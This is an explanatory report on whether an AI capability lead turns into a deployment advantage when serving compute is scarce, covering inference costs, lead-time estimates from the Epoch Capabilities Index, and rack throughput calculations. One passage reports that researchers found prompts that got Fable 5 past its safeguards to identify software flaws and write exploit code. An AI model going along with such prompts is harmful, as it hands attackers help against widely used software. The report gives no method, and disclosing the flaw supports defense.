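# Does a Lead in AI Capability Become a Deployment Advantage When Serving Compute Is Scarce?

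## What a capability lead and a deployment advantage are

An AI developer has a capability lead when its best model is more capable than a rival's. The usual measure is lead time, the number of months the rival needs to match the leader's current model. A deployment advantage means getting more valuable work out of AI than a rival does over the same period. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for both, as do the United States and China. A better model helps to get more work done, but it needs chips to run, and in 2026 demand for AI has been growing faster than the supply of those chips, as the newsletter Second Thoughts described in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). People measure computing power, or compute, in chips, operations per second, or the electric power that the chips draw.

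### Training and serving

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into more text. Training, which sets these numbers, can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Lennart Heim. The result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Serving, which engineers also call inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The chips process text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and each token of an answer takes another round of calculation.

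Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, wrote the compute that a model uses over its lifetime roughly as

$$C \approx ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + dNI$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens per answer. (Post-training is the tuning that follows the main training run.) Only the last term grows with use. Ord's rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class are a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. With these figures, serving has used as much compute as the main training run after ten billion answers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that ChatGPT was sending about four billion messages a day by September 2025. At that rate, ten billion answers take two and a half days. Ord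 leaves out the constants, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in serving, so a week is a closer estimate.

Most internet services have no equivalent of that last term. A heavy user of Google's office software costs Google little more than a light one, which is why a flat monthly fee works. Heim points out that with AI, someone who uses the model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, and ten times as many users, each using it ten times as much, need close to a hundred times the compute. These ratios are approximate because chips process many people's requests together, so adding a user to a machine with spare capacity costs little. When the machine is full, the next user needs new chips, which the developer often had to order before it knew how many customers it would have.

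A developer with a capability lead has a better model, which is stored as a file. A deployment advantage depends on machines that someone has already bought, housed and connected to power, and the developer with the better model may not have enough of them. For example, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic, which many insiders then thought was ahead, capped its customers' use at peak hours, while OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

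Customers can also be slow to adopt new models. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described two fast curves, one for what models can do and another, downstream of it, for their spread through the economy. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He said that an individual programmer can start using it at once, but large companies adopt it many months after start-ups do, because it has to pass legal and then security review before someone sets it up for everyone. Patel called diffusion "cope", arguing that companies hire people all the time, which is much more trouble than installing software that can read the firm's whole message history in minutes. If Patel is right, slow uptake mostly means that the models still cannot do the jobs, and a real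 capability lead would show up in use quickly. Amodei has a product to sell, but his example is concrete, and if an AI company's lead lasts six months, an adoption delay of "many months" could use up most of it.

### Three meanings of "deployment advantage"

People use "deployment advantage" to mean at least three things. One is reach, the number of people or firms that a developer serves. A count of users gives each one equal weight, however much they use. Google probably produces more tokens than anyone, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) presumes that many of its requests are short ones from its search engine. According to Second Thoughts, a software engineer running several AI agents can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

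"Deployment advantage" can also mean an advantage in valuable work, measured by how many tasks the AI completes and how much each is worth to whoever requested it. This report uses the term in that sense from here on. Valuable work is harder to observe than reach. Revenue is probably the closest proxy, though flat-rate plans distort it because their heaviest users can use more compute than their fees cover. Token counts are a worse proxy because a weak model may use ten times as many tokens as a good one on the same task.

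"Deployment advantage" can also mean exclusive uses, which customers cannot get from any rival at any price. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers could use its strongest model, Mythos, in their work, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. An exclusive use may need very few chips. For example, a dangerous flaw in widely used software has to be found only once, and finding it can be worth more than a million routine answers. But exclusivity ends when a rival catches up, so it depends on how long the lead lasts in a way that reach does not. This report returns to reach and exclusive uses where they affect the amount of valuable work or would change which company comes out ahead.

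### The older argument about running many copies

Earlier writing on advanced AI mostly passed over the problem of serving, because simple arithmetic seemed to show that there would be plenty of compute for it. One example is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which is about whether AI systems could overpower humanity rather than about market share, but the same arithmetic applies. Karnofsky imagined a human-level system, arriving around 2036, that takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The training operations would be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could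 then earn money to rent hardware for more copies.

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* why language models in general should behave this way. Under the training recipe Finnveden used, a model with p parameters trains on about 20p tokens. Running the model costs an amount proportional to p for each token, and training costs three times that per token, so the total training bill grows with the square of p. If training took N seconds and the developer then switches the same chips over to serving, they produce

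$$\frac{3 \times 20p}{N}$$

tokens per second. The parameter count is on top of the fraction, so a bigger and dearer model leaves its owner with more output on launch day. Finnveden worked this through for a training run that used a quarter of the world's graphics processors and similar chips for a year, and got about 23 million tokens per second, enough for some 500,000 copies working at 50 tokens per second each. On this picture the leader deploys at scale at once, and a capability lead simply is a deployment advantage. The idea is still in circulation. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), wrote that developers could repurpose the resources used to train a powerful model "to run millions of instances of it".

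The algebra holds, but several of the things that went into it have changed.

Developers now get better answers by letting a model work longer on each one. Ord observed that if a new model owes its ability to a hundredfold increase in compute per task, its developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks on the first day as if the same ability had come from a bigger training run. Agents, which are models that work through long jobs on their own using other software, also increase the compute used per task. Anthropic's *Multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and that groups of agents use about fifteen times as many as a chat.

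The number of tokens that chips can produce also depends on context, the text a model has to take into account while it writes, such as a long document or a company's code. Finnveden's formula assumes that each token takes the same amount of compute however much context there is. In practice, the chips must compare each new token with everything before it, and must store and reread a record of all that text. Epoch AI estimated how fast the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model (one whose developer has published the parameters), at the end of 2025. The chips could have produced 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of context per request, but only 500 million, a fortieth as much, with 128,000.

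Larger models also need more compute for each token, so fewer copies can run on the same serving compute. Serving compute is limited because the training cluster doesn't fall idle once a model is trained. Training is continuous, Heim says, and recent reports suggest that something like 60% of compute goes to research and development. The older argument assumed that the training cluster grew along with the model and was then free to run it.

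The number of copies could still be large. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens a job takes. If one token does as much as a token's worth of human thought, OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day amount to 80 million workers. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on a set of software tasks, the same output amounts to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Millions of copies is therefore still a fair guess, but it no longer follows that millions are enough to meet demand.

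In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt reached a much lower figure for the first systems that match top human experts. He assumed that such a system costs ten times as much as the person it replaces, that the person costs $300 an hour, that the developer has $15 million worth of compute per hour, and that the AI works four hours for every hour a human does. This gives 20,000 human equivalents. Greenblatt thought it plausible that the scarcity would last three months or less, because efficiency was improving perhaps twentyfold a year or faster. Three months would still be half of a developer's six-month lead, though it may matter little to how AI changes the world over a decade.

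For the same reason, falling costs help the leader less than one might expect. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of a given level of capability drops about tenfold a year, which is roughly threefold over six months. But the newest models have tended to be more expensive to use than the ones they replaced. By the time the leader's current model is cheap to serve, the rival will probably have a similar one.

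### Lab A and Lab B

Suppose Lab A has the better model and Lab B needs six months to match it, but Lab B has twice the compute.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 6 months | none |
| Total compute | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Share for serving | 40% | 40% |
| Compute for serving | 0.8 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Compute needed per task | 2 units | 1 unit |

A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Both labs use the same kind of chips and run them equally well, so a gigawatt provides the same amount of compute at either lab. Lab A's model needs twice the compute per task because it is larger, runs for longer on each answer, or both.

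The sizes are realistic for the recent past. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (2026), OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW in a memo to investors and guessed Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had reason to make the comparison flattering. The 40% for serving fits the research share that Heim mentions and is close to the 44% that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025.

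The table does not settle which lab gets more valuable work done in the six months. That depends on how many tasks Lab B's model can already do well enough, what the remaining tasks are worth, and whether Lab A can find more chips in time. The assessment runs in this order:

1. Measure the capability lead and estimate how many months it will last.
2. Calculate how much work each side's chips can serve.
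3. Sort the uses of AI by how much serving capacity they need.
4. Find out how each lab divides its compute between research and customers.
5. Ask whether the leader can finance new capacity, or outbid rivals for existing capacity, before the lead runs out.
6. For countries, compare total serving capacity and the speed at which firms, households, governments and armed forces put AI to use.

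## Measuring the lead and how long it lasts

Nobody can observe lead time directly, because it depends on when a rival will match a model that already exists. Researchers instead estimate it by looking up when the leader's models first reached the follower's current score. They need a scale that can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests.

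### From points to months

The ECI borrows a method from educational testing, in which a score depends on both the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test. As the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, described it, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. A model of capability C should then score about

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

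A model whose capability equals D scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch sets OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6, slightly above GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on November 18, 2025. No leading model scored exactly 151.6, so Kimi K2.6's lag depends on how it is measured. The lag is five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if measured from GPT-5. A straight line between those two models' scores puts the frontier at 151.6 in late September 2025, about seven months before Kimi K2.6.

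Epoch AI's own rule sets a lower bar for catching up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times, recomputed the index each time, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six months if the open model must have the higher score.

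A gap in points also converts to months if the frontier moves at a steady pace. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. Kimi K2.6 scored 6.6 points below GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, and 7.8 below GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal six or seven months.

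All of these figures look backward, while the lead time in the Lab A example looks forward. If the gap is G points, and the leader and follower gain g<sub>L</sub> and g<sub>F</sub> points a year, then in years

$$\text{backward lag} = \frac{G}{g_L} \qquad\qquad \text{forward lead} = \frac{G}{g_F}$$

The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. They can also differ when the leader makes a sudden jump. The backward lag stays the same on the day of the jump, because the jump does not change the date on which the leader passed the follower's present score.

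For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 and a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward estimate was the time from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with an estimated ECI of 161, to when a Chinese model should match it. This was 11 months based on the trend for Chinese models as a group, and eight to nine months based on the trends for Moonshot and its competitor Z.ai. Each trend is extrapolated from a few models, but the estimates suggest that a lag of five months can coexist with a lead of eight months or more.

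### The gap in late 2026

Most recent estimates compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the best open models are mostly Chinese. In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 also scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the newest count, measures how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*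 uses a version of the ECI limited to hacking and computer defense.

| Source | Follower | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, average for 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
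| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Cyber ECI | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 3 |

Kimi K3 set off an argument over whether Chinese models had closed the gap with American ones. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that the gap was down to "a matter of weeks". The newsletter Interconnects put it at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. But the blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might widen to as much as nine months, citing export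 controls and American efforts to stop Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs.

Three to eight months is a fair range for the lead in released models at the end of 2026. The low end fits everyday coding and office tasks better, and the high end fits hacking and difficult mathematics.

The press often gives the gap as a percentage, which does not convert to months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that in March the best American model led by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. Arena's points work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that users should prefer the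 American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% means very little, since only differences between ratings matter. If Arena added a thousand points to every model's rating, the same lead would be 1.6%.

### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is saturation. Take two models 8 ECI points apart and a benchmark with a slope of 0.2. If the benchmark's difficulty is halfway between them, they score 69% and 31%. If it is 20 points below the weaker model, they score 99.6% and 98.2%, and a reader could easily conclude that the follower has caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued for this kind of reason in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to an era, and that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks.

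The choice of tests matters as much. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks with Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity or work with very long documents. Moonshot also left out FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was then seven months old.

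Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

The two very different lags for Kimi K3 in the table both come from the blogger scaling01, in the same week. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 reads it as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability. But a company selling AI earns much of its money from everyday usefulness. If most customers want short coding jobs and routine agent work, the shorter lag, from the Artificial Analysis index, is the better guide to how long the leader can charge extra for them.

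Gaps differ by skill even between American labs. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The two-point overall gap amounts to less than two months of progress at the usual pace, so Lab A's six-month lead is large for a race between American labs and closer to the gap between the United States and China.

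Kimi K3 had a much larger deficit in hacking. It scored 32.2% in a British and American study in which the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that the size of the gap depends on the kind of cyber test, with a smaller one on narrow tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, took this as a sign that open models generalize less well than their scores suggest. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.)

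None of these measures includes the cost of a result, which matters a lot to a lab that is short of chips. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $0.95 for Kimi K3, $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, according to Flanders-China. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute. Still, a customer with a fixed budget could buy nearly three Kimi K3 tasks for each Fable 5 task, and would need a good reason to choose the better model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2, a later version, is already too high to justify for many tasks. High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard for an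 employee.

### Public and internal leads

Indexes cover models that outsiders can test. A developer may have a better model internally, so its internal lead can be longer than its public one. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A lab that withholds its best model can still use it for research and keeps its whole internal lead, but it loses part of its public lead because its rival keeps working while customers wait.

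Labs withhold models for various reasons. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers in November instead. At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would not put new frontier models on general release until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new model in its own capabilities research, which also uses up a little of its internal lead.

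A government can also take a model off the market. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from both, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

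The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing this down, but in its tests every other model could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

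The suspension lasted 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead or a fifth of the 93 days that Raschka measured in December. The order also affected Anthropic's engineers, because it covered the company's own foreign employees.

Withholding a model may also make the lead last longer, because rivals that cannot send it questions have to reach the same level of capability without using its answers.

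### How leads shrink and how labs renew them

Published methods spread quickly. In 2024, DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps while it writes. This reduces the memory traffic that slows down serving. Moonshot built the technique into Kimi K2.6, as Epoch AI notes in its study of serving capacity. Such borrowing probably helps explain why the Council on Foreign Relations found a much narrower gap among Chinese developers than between China and the United States.

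Followers can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers or having it grade their model's work. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and treats the American campaign against it as political. That campaign includes a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

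It is unclear how much distillation helps. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, and scaling01 thought this might mark the start of large-scale distillation. But scaling01 also listed more ordinary explanations: catching up is easier when someone else has shown what works, labs can train for the skills that a popular index rewards, and the two Chinese labs in the comparison were the fastest-growing ones.

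More efficient algorithms let a follower reach the same capability with less compute, though the leader can use them too. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has an ECI of 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, compared with 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5, but labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If these estimates are right, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 less than six months after its release with about an eleventh of the training compute. The comparison does not show how much of the difference in compute came from better algorithms and how much from distillation.

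The leader renews its lead by releasing a better model. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model in Epoch AI's index was 6.1 points ahead of it. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The lag therefore looks shorter when measured just after the follower's release than just after the leader's, which is one reason to prefer averages.

### When progress speeds up

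The same lag in time is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year, so a developer six months behind was about 3 points behind. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag is 7 points, and at the 25 points a year that scaling01 estimated for Anthropic, it would be more than 12. The gap can also be measured by the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By scaling01's figures, that length doubles about every four months, so a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. If the length doubled every two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

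If the gap in points stays constant, the lag in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Eight points took 16 months to cover at the old pace, but take about seven months at 14 points a year and less than four at 25. A leader could keep the same margin in ability and have less and less time to benefit from it. Epoch AI's figures for open models look more like a constant lag, since the average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

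Even so, a bigger gap in ability may not bring in more work. Faster AI research doesn't shorten a large company's legal and security reviews or the construction of a data center. And a follower that can do a job well enough has caught up for that job, however far ahead the leader is. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry, wrote that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. A faster-moving leader gains most from jobs that no model can do yet, because once it can do them, it may be the only supplier for a while.

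Lab A is in this position. If it releases nothing new, Lab B catches up at the end of month six. If A instead releases a better model in month four, and B again needs six months to match it, A stays ahead until month ten. A could stay ahead indefinitely by repeating this. But from month six, B can do everything A's first model could, with twice A's compute for serving. A is the only lab that can offer each new ability for just six months, or four if it spends the first two testing the model in-house.

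## Calculating how much work a stock of chips can serve

Lab A has 0.8 gigawatts of chips for serving. How many tasks those chips can complete depends on the model and on what customers ask it to do. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 can produce text at an acceptable speed for about 12,000 people with short prompts, or for only about 300 agents with very long ones.

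### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Two speeds therefore matter: how many operations the chip can do per second, and how many bytes it can move per second, which engineers call memory bandwidth. The chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, for example by loading the next layer of a model while it works on the current one. So the time for a job is roughly the longer of the two:

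$$t = \max(t_{\text{compute}},\ t_{\text{bandwidth}})$$

Serving starts with prefill, when the model reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel. They fetch each parameter once and use it on all those tokens, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck. Prefill also fills the key-value (KV) cache, the model's record of the text so far. Without this cache, the chips would have to process the entire text again for each new token.

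In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to produce tokens one by one. For every token, they read the parameters again, along with the user's whole KV cache. They do only a little arithmetic on each number they read, so the bottleneck is memory bandwidth.

If a rack served one person at a time, it would read hundreds of gigabytes to write part of a word. Providers avoid this by batching, or processing many people's requests together. One reading of the parameters then produces a token for everyone in the batch. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of data read from each person's KV cache, because each person's text is different and the chips must read every cache separately.

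### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI did this calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 chips connected closely enough to work as one machine. It assumed that each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, which is a little more than the average on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models.

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, because it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can do 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second at that precision and read 576 terabytes per second from memory.

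During prefill, each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so the parameters alone need

$$\frac{2 \times 32 \times 10^{9} \times 8{,}000}{7.2 \times 10^{17}} \approx 0.7 \text{ milliseconds}$$

for each request. Attention, the step that compares each token with the earlier ones, brings this to about 1 millisecond. The chips also spend 0.9 milliseconds reading the parameters, but only once for the whole batch.

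During decode, the chips read all 500 gigabytes of model weights a thousand times, once per output token. This takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. For each user, reading a KV cache of about 280 megabytes a thousand times adds half a millisecond, and the arithmetic adds another half a millisecond.

Since the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode, providers use them to start on the next batch's prompts, a technique that engineers call chunked prefill. All the arithmetic can then overlap with all the reading, and a batch of B users takes

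$$t \approx \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B) \text{ milliseconds}$$

| Users in the batch | Time per batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

The two terms are equal at 869 users. Below that number, the rack spends most of its time reading parameters, which it must do however many users it serves, so another user adds very little time. Above it, arithmetic is the bottleneck and each extra user adds 1.5 milliseconds, so everyone gets a slower answer while the rack's total output stays the same. The crossover is only a rough figure. Elsewhere in its article, Epoch AI puts the arithmetic of decode at 0.3 milliseconds per user, which would move the crossover to nearly 1,100 users.

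Epoch AI's full model, which includes some refinements, gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second, but real racks are slower. To correct for this, Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, from a public collection by SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowers the estimate to about 400,000 tokens per second, which is still an extrapolation because even the largest Kimi test ran on much less than a full rack.

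The fixed delay also makes it worthwhile to use batches well above 869, since a larger batch spreads the delay over more users. In practice, users' tolerance for slow output limits the batch size. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens per second, roughly what Moonshot's own service delivers. At that speed, 400,000 tokens per second is enough for about 11,400 users.

Batching lowers the cost per token as a provider gains users, but the savings level off early. A company with a few hundred users pays far more per token than one with ten thousand. Growing from there to a hundred million users brings no further savings from batching, because the extra work just fills more racks. Labs A and B are both well past the point where the savings level off.

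### What longer prompts cost

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the faster GB300 racks. Together they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI scaled its estimate up to cover all of them. The last column of the table also counts the prompts, by multiplying the number of requests by their full length.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | Tokens read and written per second |
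|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The middle row is typical of requests from coding agents, though long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens.

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the top row to the bottom, mostly because the chips have to process 16 times as much text for every answer. Counting prompts as well as output, they process a little over a third as many tokens, and this remaining fall comes from attention. When a prompt is 16 times as long, the work on the parameters takes 16 times as long, rising from 0.7 to 11 milliseconds. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its time grows with the square of the length, or 256-fold, from about 0.3 to about 70 milliseconds.

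But the estimate for long prompts is probably too low for agents. It treats every request as new, whereas an agent usually rereads the same files and instructions dozens of times. If the provider keeps the KV cache between requests, the chips can skip most of the prefill. They still have to read the cache during decode, which for 128,000 tokens takes about 8 milliseconds per thousand tokens of output at full bandwidth, a tenth of the time prefill would take. When Epoch AI estimated what engineers could buy with a fixed budget, it assumed that 80% of their prompt tokens would come from a cache. With that much reuse, the same racks could serve several times as many agents as the bottom row suggests, provided they have somewhere to store the caches.

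### Supply and demand

In theory, the chips of late 2025 could handle all the existing traffic. Google's chief executive said in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that the company's total was over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or 1.2 billion per second. That figure very likely includes prompts. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google was producing about 130 million output tokens per second, less than 1% of the 20 billion in the table. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the traffic of all providers at about 5 billion tokens per second. If this also includes prompts, the Blackwell racks running Kimi K2.6 could have processed all of it in 3% of their time with short prompts, or 8% with the longest.

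This is hard to reconcile with the shortages that labs reported in 2026, but several factors help explain the difference. Labs use much of their compute for research. Epoch AI has also found that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a world total is a poor guide to what any one of them can serve. Providers need enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, and the leading models are larger than Kimi K2.6. A lab can therefore run short and have to cap its customers' use while chips elsewhere have spare capacity.

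Demand could also grow a great deal if more people used AI as heavily as some software engineers do. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day. There are around 30 million software engineers in the world, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. Epoch AI calculates that if that 47% of engineers matched Meta's or Apple's use, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Serving the upper figure would take two-thirds of the world's Blackwell racks if prompts were 25,000 tokens long. If prompts were 128,000 tokens long, it would take eight times as many racks as exist.

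The growth rates of supply and demand are what matter over the life of a capability lead. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold. It concluded that a compute crunch was probably near or already under way. Newer figures for both growth rates are lower.

| | Period | Growth per year |
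|---|---|---|
| Serving capacity, fixed model (Epoch AI) | Trend as of May 2026 | 3.4 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | 2024 to October 2026 | 2.5 times |
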